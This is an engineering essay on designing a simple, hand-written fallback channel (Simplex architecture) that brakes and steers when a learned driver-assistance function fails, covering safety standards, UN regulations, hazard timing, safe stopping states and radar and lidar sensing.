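# A simple non-learning fallback channel for learned driver-assistance functions: design, comfort and cost

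## What a fallback channel is and why learned driving functions get one

A fallback channel is a second, much simpler control function that takes over when a car's main driving or assistance function fails. Engineers write it by hand, limit it to a few duties such as holding the lane and braking, and develop it separately from the main function. Cars need one more now that developers have moved from programming driving functions to training them. A trained function is usually a neural network, a large mathematical formula whose numbers a computer adjusts until the output matches recorded driving. Nobody can predict with certainty what it will output in a situation unlike the recordings.

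A driver is supervising a motorway assistant that keeps the lane and the distance to the car ahead at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s). A neural network turns camera images into steering and speed commands. A car has stopped in the lane with its lights off. The training data held few such scenes, and the network does not detect the car, so the assistant holds its speed and covers 100 metres in three seconds. A radar sensor in the bumper picks up an echo closing at 33 m/s. A short program compares the distance left with the distance needed to stop, about 70 metres under hard braking on a dry road, and brakes while there is still room to stop. It can do this without identifying the object as a car or a trailer.

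Failures of this kind have occurred in fatal crashes. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes under automated control with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system had not detected a large object in the car's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a barrier). In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. They caution that these lapses did not necessarily cause the crashes. In September 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. Opening an investigation does not establish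 a cause, but a fallback brake is designed for exactly this situation, in which a stopped vehicle is ahead.

In the example, the learned function with its camera and computer is the primary channel, and the braking program with its radar is the fallback channel. A third component, the monitor, checks the primary channel and decides which channel controls the car. Here the monitor only compares two distances, but in other designs it is a separate program. The switchover is the transfer of control from the primary channel to the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) calls the primary channel, fallback channel and monitor the "high-performance controller", "safe controller" and "safety monitor", respectively. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and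 two sets of brakes.

### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement is older than learned driving and comes from factories and defence systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where a line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. The usual protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. This protects against a computer breaking, but not against a design error, which every copy shares. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, any new bug wins the vote.

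Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Simplex, a design that pairs a simple controller with a complex one. Both must satisfy the same safety requirements, but their outputs may otherwise differ. The team sorted a machine's states into operational states, mishap states in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between. They treated staying out of mishap states as a safety requirement, and speed and precision as matters of performance. The simple controller can maintain safety while the complex one, which may be full of errors, pursues performance. They demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Visitors could insert any bug into the control software while it ran, and the balancing never got worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control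 system upgrades*, applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha (2001), in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, turned the design into a general principle and questioned the common belief that diverse software is automatically more robust. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, lays out the argument with a formula. Complexity breeds bugs and budgets are finite, so let the probability that a program runs for a time t without failure be

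R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E the effort spent on it and k a constant. Suppose the whole budget buys one version with R = 0.90. Split the budget among three equally complex versions and each drops to 0.90³, or about 0.73; a majority vote among them then succeeds with a probability of only 0.82. The team has paid for diversity and got a worse system. Now spend 80 per cent of the budget on one complex version and 20 per cent on a backup a tenth as complex. The complex version comes to 0.88, the backup to 0.95, and at least one of them works with a probability of 0.994.

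That last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the two versions fail independently and that a checker always detects when the complex one has failed. With the same perfect checker, two full-complexity versions with half the budget each reach 0.964, so much of the gain comes from the checker rather than from simplicity. The backup is also simple because it does less. In the lecture's example, power steering needs a mechanical backup so that the driver can still steer when the power fails, but the backup doesn't have to keep the steering light.

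A car needs a different kind of checker from ordinary software. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, starts with a sorting program. A fast but unverified routine sorts a list, a short check confirms that the result is in order, and a slow, proven routine takes over if the check fails or time runs out. A steering or braking command may have no such check, because nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is correct. Sha therefore tests the command's consequence, and lets the system execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. In the motorway assistant, the primary channel may output any command that leaves a large enough gap ahead for the fallback to stop.

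Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. The guarantee holds only if errors in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite any faults elsewhere.

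Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, applied the idea to small-scale driving. Cars in a university laboratory had been colliding because the camera system reported their positions incorrectly. Crenshaw's Simplex version assigned a confidence level to each position and stopped the cars when that level was low. In trials, the system reported positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time.

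Learned perception is harder to back up, because a safe controller that relies on the primary channel's list of obstacles will hit a stopped car missing from that list, just as the complex controller would. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the safety layer its own detector, a geometric algorithm that groups the points measured by a lidar (a laser scanner). It does not classify objects, because avoiding a collision requires knowing only which space is occupied. This means it cannot lose a pedestrian by relabelling them. The algorithm is also simple enough that the researchers could derive how tall an obstacle must be to be detected with certainty at a given distance, and from that how fast the car may go. They tested the response in simulation by deliberately injecting detection failures, and the only override was a full stop. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA have since brought the same broad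 idea into production.

### Faults, performance limitations and levels of automation

Sha's group designed Simplex to handle bugs and broken computers. In the motorway example, the camera and computer work and the software runs as built, yet the output is dangerous. Car safety engineering covers these two situations in separate standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) compares them. ISO 26262 covers faults, which include random hardware failures and mistakes in hardware or software design. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or that people foreseeably misuse. A dangerous output from a system without a fault, such as an unrecognised pedestrian, is a performance limitation. The distinction matters for the monitor because a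 self-test that checks for dead sensors and crashed programs will pass while the car heads for the obstacle.

ISO 26262 also sets how rigorously engineers must develop a part. They rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injury (S1 to S3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for people to control the outcome (C1 to C3). Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The levels in the standard's table match the sum of the three numbers, where 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM, for quality management, which carries no ASIL requirements.

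Controllability depends heavily on whether somebody is watching the road. At automation level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. The motorway assistant is a level 2 function. At level 3, the car does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the function is designed for. The driver may attend to something else but must take the wheel when the car asks. Level 3 has arrived slowly. *Eine Null-Fehler-KI ist eine völlige Illusion* (ATZelektronik, 2024) reports that only two manufacturers in the world offered it at the time, both for speeds up to 60 km/h.

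A hazard rated S3 and E4 gets ASIL C if an attentive driver can normally control it (C2) and ASIL D if not (C3). Relying on the driver thus lowers the grade, sometimes further than the danger warrants. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a level 2 hands-off driving function that switches on by mistake on an unsuitable road. In the fault analysis, they rated this QM because the driver stays responsible. Under ISO 21448, they still found that severe injury was possible and that a learned perception function misjudging the road could be a cause.

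### Why a learned function is hard to certify alone

To certify a conventional function, engineers write down what it must do, trace each requirement to a piece of code, and inspect and test that code. With a learned function, this process fails at the first step, because developers supply examples instead of rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) cites ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle standard for AI safety, which defines an AI model as drawing inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The network stores what it learns from the examples in its parameters, and no reviewer can read through those to find the part that handles stationary cars.

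Its errors are also rare and hard to anticipate. A very small change in the input can greatly change the output. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which altering a single pixel was enough. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) adds that a network may give wrong answers even for images from its own training set. In driving, one error can also lead to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network trained by imitation drifts slightly from the path a human would take, meets views that were rare in its training data, and then makes larger errors. Good average performance is weak evidence about such cases, and road testing alone would take an impractical number of kilometres to show that they are rare enough.

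Retraining is another reason to add a fallback. In *Bringing the best technology safely into the vehicle*, Hengl reports an example from Reinhard Stolle of the research institute Fraunhofer IKS: a car must recognise scooter riders even if there were none on the streets when it was developed. Teaching a network about scooters can shift parameters throughout it, including those that matter for detecting stationary cars, so developers cannot assume that earlier test results hold for the new version. If the fallback stays the same across updates, the evidence for it remains valid, provided that the car around it has not changed either.

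Nolte and colleagues object that engineers blame too much of this on AI. No developer can foresee every situation on a public road, whether the function is learned or written by hand. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the fallback. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce spurious radar reflections, and a simple braking program could stop the car because of one. Engineers can see why a hand-written function braked, but the function can still be wrong. The fallback's advantage is mostly its narrow task, which leaves engineers far fewer situations to get wrong.

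### How far formal guarantees have come

A mathematical proof that the learned function behaves safely would weaken the case for a second channel, but such a proof is hard to obtain. Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the output stays within set bounds for every input in some range. Bansal and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Some solvers divide the problem into cases, but the number of cases rises steeply as the network grows. Others pass a whole range of inputs through the network at once, which is faster but can give bounds too loose to prove anything. In a car, the bounds get looser from step to step because each command changes what the camera records next.

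Verification is improving. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine the two approaches, keep track of how each time step depends on the previous one, and report significant improvements over earlier solvers. They also write that the best existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of autonomous vehicles. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) studies end-to-end steering, in which one network turns camera images into steering commands, and aims for proofs that cover conditions in which the car never drove. A proof about steering would not show whether the car brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible for now and uses Simplex to compensate while the system runs.

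Even with faster solvers, it would be hard to prove that a learned function detects stationary cars. A proof requires an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has a formula that specifies which of all possible camera images contain a stationary car. The requirement for a radar-based brake can be stated exactly, since the program must command full braking whenever the measured distance falls below the stopping distance. Engineers can prove that the program does this, but the proof does not cover whether the radar measured the distance correctly.

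The case for a fallback depends on whether its safety benefit outweighs its cost and its drawbacks for the driver. The benefit depends on what so simple a function can guarantee at 120 km/h, when its sensors have limits too. The drawbacks are needless braking and an assistant that withdraws when it could have carried on. The cost includes the second channel's sensors and computer, the monitor, and testing the two channels together. These may make even a short program expensive to add, although people often call a simple fallback the cheaper route to safety.

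## Deciding what the fallback must guarantee

Engineers work out what a fallback must guarantee by listing what the car could do wrong. The cause does not matter at this stage, because a failed computer, a programming mistake and a failure to recognise another car can all lead to the same missing brake command. For each item on the list, the team specifies what the fallback must achieve and how quickly. The motorway assistant only steers and controls speed, so its list has four entries: the car does not brake when it should, brakes when it should not, leaves its lane, or suddenly loses the function altogether.

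### Four hazards and the time they leave

In the stopped-car case, the learned function fails to brake. If the radar detects the obstacle at 150 metres and the car needs 70 metres to stop, braking must start within 80 metres, which the car covers in 2.4 seconds. A warning may get the driver to brake in that time. After that, the fallback has to brake by itself, and the car travels another 3.3 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

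If the team rates this hazard S3 and E3, the hazard gets ASIL B when drivers can normally brake in time (C2) and ASIL C when they cannot (C3). The team may later split the ASIL between the two channels.

Unneeded braking endangers whoever is behind. Suppose a car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. If the assistant brakes to a standstill, the follower needs a gap of 50 metres (1.5 s × 33.3 m/s) to avoid a collision, so it hits the car in front. If the assistant brakes at 8 m/s² but releases the brake after one second, the gap shrinks by only 12 metres. The fallback must therefore be ready to brake fully on the first good evidence of an obstacle, and must release the brake within about a second if further radar readings do not confirm it.

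The fallback can do little about unneeded braking by the primary channel, because the camera may have seen a pedestrian whom the radar missed. If the fallback then vetoed the brake, the car would hit the pedestrian, which is worse than a rear-end collision. It is better to let the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

Leaving the lane can take very little time. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane of 3.75 metres has about 0.9 metres on either side. If the steering goes straight in a bend of radius r, the car's sideways offset after t seconds is

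y = v²t²/(2r)

With v = 33.3 m/s and r = 1,000 m, the car reaches the line in 1.3 seconds. An actively wrong steering command can take it there sooner. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers supervised assistants, generally limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A fault that reached both limits would put the car over the line in about one second. Capping the primary channel's steering at 1 m/s² beyond what the bend needs extends this time to 1.3 seconds. That is still too short for many drivers, who first have to notice the drift, so the fallback has to correct it. If the fallback starts steering back within half a second, the car strays by about half a metre and stays in its lane.

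A sudden loss of function combines these dangers because the system stops both steering and monitoring the distance. A fallback that first had to start up would take over too late in the bend. For this reason, the backup in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) continuously analyses the situation and plans its manoeuvre, even while the primary channel drives. If such a backup takes control within 0.2 seconds, the car in the bend will have drifted at most two centimetres.

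### Level 2: bridging the time until the driver takes over

At level 2, the driver is legally the main backup. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to driver control assistance systems, the UN's name for level 2 functions. The driver must be able to control whatever the system does when it fails, reaches its limits or switches off, with an allowance for reaction time. After a failure, the system must end its assistance safely, and gradually if that is safe. If the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking, the system must not suddenly withdraw steering support.

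The regulation uses "shall" for what a system must always achieve and "shall aim to" for what circumstances may prevent. A system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid the collision or make it less severe. This requirement is little help if the network fails to detect a stopped car. However, the car must also have an automatic emergency brake, which the assistance system must not suppress, so part of the fallback's braking function may already be in the car.

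The warning times in the regulation indicate roughly how long the fallback may have to wait for the driver. The assistant must ask the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, by which time the car has covered 167 metres. It must intensify the request within another three seconds. If the driver still does not respond, it must start a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first intensified warning. In the slowest permitted case, the stop therefore begins after 18 seconds and 600 metres.

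A failure requires a faster response, and the regulation lets the system go straight to its strongest warning, which tells the driver to take control immediately. The ten seconds then start at the failure. If the primary channel no longer works, only the fallback can keep the car in its lane and at its distance from the vehicle ahead during that time, and then stop it.

### Level 3: reaching a standstill alone

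A level 3 driver may be watching a film when the primary channel fails. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that have separate carriageways and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. When it needs the driver, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not react, the system waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. The same timer can serve levels 2 and 3, because ten seconds is the shortest normal wait at level 3 and the longest at level 2 after the strongest warning.

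During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. Stopping from 120 km/h at that rate takes 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. Once stationary, the car may not move off again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the system is allowed to start the manoeuvre at once, brake harder and fall short of the regulation's other requirements. The manufacturer must declare beforehand which failures trigger an immediate stop. A single failed sensor does not normally count as severe, so the car must keep driving without it while waiting for the driver to take over.

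This exception makes a simple fallback much more plausible at level 3, because the fallback can begin stopping the car immediately instead of replacing the primary channel for ten seconds. But the exception applies only to failures, and no component has failed when the network does not detect a stationary car, so the system must still stop behind it.

Both regulations keep changing. The Council of the EU listed changes to both among the items the UN's vehicle forum might adopt in June 2026, so a team should check these figures against the latest amendments before building to them.

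The forum's newest rules concern automated driving more broadly. In June 2026 it approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet binding. United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

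The new rules require a "mitigated risk condition" but leave its form largely to the manufacturer. They specify when the car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these negotiations. The drafters expect the car to stop fully with the parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE observed that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The rules for handing back control are also still under discussion. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council proposed that certain systems should begin to switch off at a user's request only if they determine that the user is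 able to drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Choosing the safe state

SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition also does not specify where the car should be. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) cites an older version, which describes a condition to which a user or the system may bring the car to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Since its 2021 revision, the definition has also required the car to be stable and stopped. A team designing a motorway fallback has four realistic candidates for a safe state, and only the two that end in a standstill meet the revised definition.

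The simplest fallback is to warn the driver and hand over control. It needs no knowledge of the road, and it is the legally assumed response at level 2. It is enough when a failure develops slowly, such as when dirt gradually covers the camera, but if the car is one second from the lane marking, the fallback must steer before handing over.

Slowing down in the lane gives the driver more time to respond. At 80 km/h the car has 44 per cent of the kinetic energy it had at 120 km/h, and it travels at roughly the speed of the lorries in the right-hand lane. The benefit is less clear in the left-hand lane, where others may be driving at 130 km/h or more. Under Regulation 157, a car may slow down while it waits for the driver but may not stop without a reason, so slowing works as an intermediate stage.

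A car can stop in its lane without the driver's help and without a view to the side or rear. ISO 23793-1 (2024) distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder and specifies tests for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. A straight stop is of little use at 120 km/h because the car would cross the line in a 1,000-metre bend long before it stopped. An in-lane stop avoids this but leaves a stationary car on the motorway, the same kind of obstacle that the primary channel missed in the running example. Törngren and colleagues warn that simply stopping could be highly risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

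Stopping on the shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but the car must first be able to reach it. In *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, a study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues define the target as "standstill at a safe place" and make the probability of reaching it depend on time and on how much of the car still works. They sort the loss of function into four classes. With a low or moderate loss, the car can move towards the shoulder one lane at a time, but it must check that each lane change is feasible and may have to repeat the check until a gap appears. With a great or very great loss, they consider a stop in the car's own lane imperative. They give probabilities for the lane changes only as examples and recommend further research, so the study supports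 the ranking better than any particular number.

The legal part of the study finds that stopping in the lane normally carries more risk than stopping on the shoulder, and that in either place the danger usually ends only when somebody has secured the scene. It also applies different standards to an automatic stop depending on the level of automation. At level 2, the stop is an added safety benefit, so its limitations are easier to accept. At levels 3 and 4, it compensates for a danger that the automation created by letting the driver look away, and the study concludes that the manufacturer must provide it.

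The best-known case of a pull-over going wrong happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. The engineering firm Exponent, in a review for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

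Pulling over was a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre for the collision the software had registered, but it became dangerous because the software's assessment of the situation was wrong. A simple fallback with one forward-facing radar would have even less information about what lay beside or beneath the car. After any detected collision, the fallback should therefore brake to a standstill and keep the car stopped until a person decides otherwise. Regulation 171 similarly bars the assistant from resuming speed control without driver input after an emergency braking system has stopped the car.

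The motorway assistant's fallback therefore stops the car in its own lane. It warns the driver at once, slows from 120 to 80 km/h over ten seconds and then, if the driver has not taken over, brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s². The car stops after about 16 seconds and 340 metres, compared with 18 seconds and 472 metres if it held 120 km/h for those ten seconds before braking. Stopping on the shoulder would be safer, but the fallback would then need side and rear sensors and software to judge gaps in traffic, making it much less simple. Regulation 171 requires the automatic stop to include lane changes only if the assistant itself offers certain kinds of lane change, and this one offers none.

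### Dividing the work between the channels

The team also has to decide which channel answers for which danger. Törngren and colleagues worked on this for level 3 and above, in what they describe as a position paper; they had not yet built or tested the design. Their "nominal channel" is the primary channel, and their "safety supervisor" comprises the fallback channel and the monitor. They set themselves six principles:

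1. No single failure may bring down the automated driving system.
2. If the supervisor fails, the car must go to a minimal risk condition.
3. The design should allow for different trade-offs between cost, safety and availability.
4. The supervisor should be deterministic and transparent, which favours algorithms based on explicit models.
5. The channels should not share causes of failure.
6. The channels should fit together so that the supervisor takes over when necessary, and only then.

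Under the rule on supervisor failure, a car must stop driving itself once its backup fails, even if its primary channel works perfectly. An unreliable fallback therefore makes the whole function less available. At level 2 the consequence is milder, because the assistant can hand over to a driver who is already watching the road.

Their table of responsibilities, restated here for the motorway example, assigns each problem either to a channel, which detects it while driving, or to the designers. The "platform" is the rest of the car, such as the brakes, steering and power supply. The "live signal" is a message the fallback channel sends regularly to show that it is running.

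| Source of danger | Primary channel | Fallback channel and monitor | Work at design time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users and surroundings | Detects | No role | Define how to estimate risk |
| Faults in the platform | Detects | No role | Design the platform to detect and handle them |
| Random hardware faults in the primary channel | Detects internally | Detects through safety constraints | Ensure independence |
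| Random hardware faults in the fallback channel | Notices the missing live signal | Detects internally | Choose redundancy to suit the requirements |
| Design faults in the primary channel | Detects internally | Detects through safety constraints | Remove as far as practical |
| Design faults in the fallback channel | Notices the missing live signal | Detects internally | Follow best safety practice |
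| Common-cause failures | No role | No role | Follow best safety practice; avoid harmful interactions |
| Performance limitations of the primary channel | Open | Open, possibly through safety constraints | Consider adding functions like today's emergency braking to the fallback |
| Performance limitations of the fallback channel | Open | Open | Minimise false alarms and missed objects |

The stopped car belongs to the row on performance limitations of the primary channel, where both entries are open. Törngren and colleagues did not assign this duty to the supervisor because a simpler, more defensive detector may catch some objects that the network misses, but may also react to objects that do not exist, creating new hazards. They think it reasonable to assume that the supervisor cannot overcome all of the primary channel's performance limitations, or at least that doing so would be difficult.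 The lidar detector that Bansal and colleagues published four years later closed part of this gap, but only for obstacles above a calculable height, which leaves many obstacles uncovered.

Performance limitations are also harder to rate than faults. A computer can crash on an empty road, where the car may have time to recover, but the network can overlook a stopped car only when there is one to hit. Törngren and colleagues point out that hazard analysis under ISO 26262 treats faults as independent of the driving situation, and that this assumption does not hold for performance limitations. A team that multiplied the probability of an error by the probability of meeting an obstacle, as if the two were unrelated, could greatly underestimate the risk.

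The "safety constraints" in the table are the conditions that tell the supervisor to take over. Internal constraints concern the health of the primary channel, for example an error message or a gap between the path it planned and the path the car is taking. External constraints concern the traffic situation, which counts as acceptable while

R̂(m, Δt) < R_max

Here R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds, m is what the sensors have observed of the surroundings, and R_max is the highest risk that the designers accept. Nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, so the car has to estimate the risk as it drives, and its perception limits how accurate the estimate can be. Törngren and colleagues report, as a key lesson of their work, that it is difficult to write constraints that cover all relevant hazards. They expect this to be easier in a well-controlled operational design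 domain. That helps the motorway assistant, which normally meets no oncoming traffic and few pedestrians. Its external constraints can be as simple as keeping more distance ahead than the car needs to stop and keeping the wheels between the lane markings.

### The requirements for the motorway assistant

The table below lists what the fallback must guarantee at 120 km/h on a dry motorway with visible lane markings and bends with a radius of at least 1,000 metres. The ten-second limit and the 50-newton steering force come from Regulation 171, and the 4 m/s² figure comes from Regulation 157. The other numbers are design choices that follow from the calculations above, and a team would have to confirm them on its own car.

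| Event | What the fallback must achieve | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The primary channel does not brake for a vehicle ahead | Command full braking; aim to avoid the collision, or else reduce the impact speed | Before the distance left falls below the stopping distance; at most 0.2 s from decision to command |
| The fallback brakes without need | Release the brakes if the radar no longer confirms an obstacle, or if the driver presses the accelerator | Within 1 s |
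| The car drifts towards the lane marking | Steer back and keep all wheels in the lane | Start within 0.5 s of the fault |
| The primary channel stops working | Take over steering and speed, keep lane and distance, tell the driver to take control | Within 0.2 s |
| The driver takes the wheel | Yield to a steering force of 50 newtons or less, without a jolt | At any time |
| The driver does not respond | Slow to 80 km/h, then stop in the lane at no more than 4 m/s² with hazard lights on | Begin the final stop 10 s after the warning |
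| The car has been in a collision | Brake to a standstill and remain there until a person acts | At once |
| The fallback itself fails | Stop sending its live signal, so that the primary channel warns the driver and hands over | Warning within 0.2 s |

Pedestrians and small debris are not on the list because a simple radar function cannot reliably detect them. The fallback may sometimes brake for them, but the team cannot count this as protection.

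A level 3 version would need stricter guarantees, because it could not rely on the driver to brake during the 2.4 seconds before the fallback must act, or to cancel a false intervention with the accelerator. Regulation 157 also permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. But it includes system failures among the circumstances that determine where the car should stop, so a fallback that can only stop in its lane after the primary channel has failed might still be allowed. Stopping behind a stationary vehicle would become a requirement rather than a goal, at every speed at which the system operates. If the sensors' range were too short for 120 km/h, the car would have to drive more slowly.

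## Building the simple function

The fallback repeats one loop many times a second. It reads the car's speed, the distance and closing speed of the nearest object in the lane, and the car's position and angle between the lane markings. A fixed rule converts these readings into a braking command and a steering command, and a final step caps both at preset limits before they reach the brakes and steering. At 20 cycles a second, a car at 120 km/h travels 1.7 metres between readings.

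With so few inputs, engineers can check the function's behaviour by hand. For example, a shorter distance or a higher closing speed should never lead to weaker braking, and an engineer can confirm on paper that this holds for every possible reading. Short code matters because full proofs are laborious. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof of correctness ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. Their own safety program had 32 lines, and they proved it correct by hand.

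Simple code also runs faster, though its run time is not necessarily more consistent. Bansal and colleagues timed their lidar detector at 7 milliseconds on average and 38 at worst, compared with 69 and 129 for the learned detector it backed up. The worst case is the one that matters, and at 120 km/h the car travels 1.3 metres in that time instead of 4.3. However, the simple detector's worst case was more than five times its average, compared with less than twice for the learned detector, so it still needs a computer that guarantees each task its allotted processing time.

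### Sensing without a learned classifier

Obtaining trustworthy inputs is much harder than writing the rule. Radar supplies two of them directly, even in darkness and fog. It measures distance from the time an echo takes to return and closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. It is less accurate at measuring direction. *RadarScenes* (2021) describes a public dataset of the same name, recorded with car radars whose accuracy in the sideways angle is rather low, which blurs the outlines of distant objects. An error of one degree shifts an object 150 metres away by 2.6 metres, enough to make a car on the hard shoulder appear to stand partly in the lane.

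Stationary objects are the worst case. Radar can distinguish a moving car from its surroundings by its closing speed, but a stopped car closes at 33.3 m/s, the same as the guardrail, the signs and the bridge behind it. Simple radar functions have often ignored all stationary echoes, which prevents many false alarms but also means they miss stopped cars.

Bridges and sign gantries can cause unnecessary braking in a function that reacts to stationary echoes. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that overhead structures triggered two of the ten automatic emergency-braking events in test data recorded by comma.ai. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but the geometry explains the problem. A bridge 4.7 metres above the road is only 1.6 degrees above the horizontal when seen from a bumper radar 150 metres away. The four production radars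 that recorded RadarScenes are two-dimensional, so they provide no height data to help distinguish a bridge from a lorry.

Those radars also have a range of only about 100 metres, according to *Simultaneous Clutter Detection and Semantic Segmentation of Moving Objects* (2023). A car at 120 km/h needs 69 metres to stop at 8 m/s² and covers another 7 during a 0.2-second delay, which leaves 0.7 seconds to decide whether an echo is real. The motorway assistant therefore needs a long-range forward radar with the 150-metre range assumed so far, which allows 2.2 seconds, or 44 readings at 20 a second. A hand-written rule could require an object to appear in the lane in eight of the last ten readings, at a distance that shrinks as fast as the car is moving. This removes stray echoes but not bridges, whose echoes are as persistent as a real obstacle's, so the radar must also measure height.

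Many production emergency brakes use neural networks to make such distinctions, usually to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. *DeepHybrid* (2022) applies the same approach to radar, training a network to sort echoes into cars, pedestrians, two-wheelers and objects a car can drive over, such as a drinks can. The echoes came from test-track drives towards parked cars, moving dummies and small metal objects. A car's existing emergency brake may therefore be a learned function itself, so the team has to check with the supplier before counting it as the fallback.

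A second sensor can confirm what the radar detects. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) evaluates a radar and camera combination in 33 staged scenarios that called for braking and three that did not. The cars drove at 20 to 30 km/h. At 120 km/h, a car has at least 16 times as much kinetic energy to lose when braking, and three scenarios are too few to show much about how often the system would brake unnecessarily.

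Lidar measures shape and position much more precisely. The detector that Bansal and colleagues used starts at the road surface in each vertical column of laser points, calculates the slope from one point to the next, and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. They tested it on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 apparent misses. They checked these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate reference labels and ten to a vehicle that the detector had found but split into two boxes, so they counted no real misses.

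In their simulation, the guarantee against hitting a stationary car held only up to 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). At the assumed braking of 7.5 m/s², that speed corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 metres. A car travelling at 33.3 m/s would need 74 metres. More laser beams would raise the speed limit, but bad weather lowers it sharply. Their rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth.

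Ultrasonic parking sensors reach only a few metres. At 120 km/h the car covers five metres in 0.15 seconds, so these sensors can help only in the last moments of a stop.

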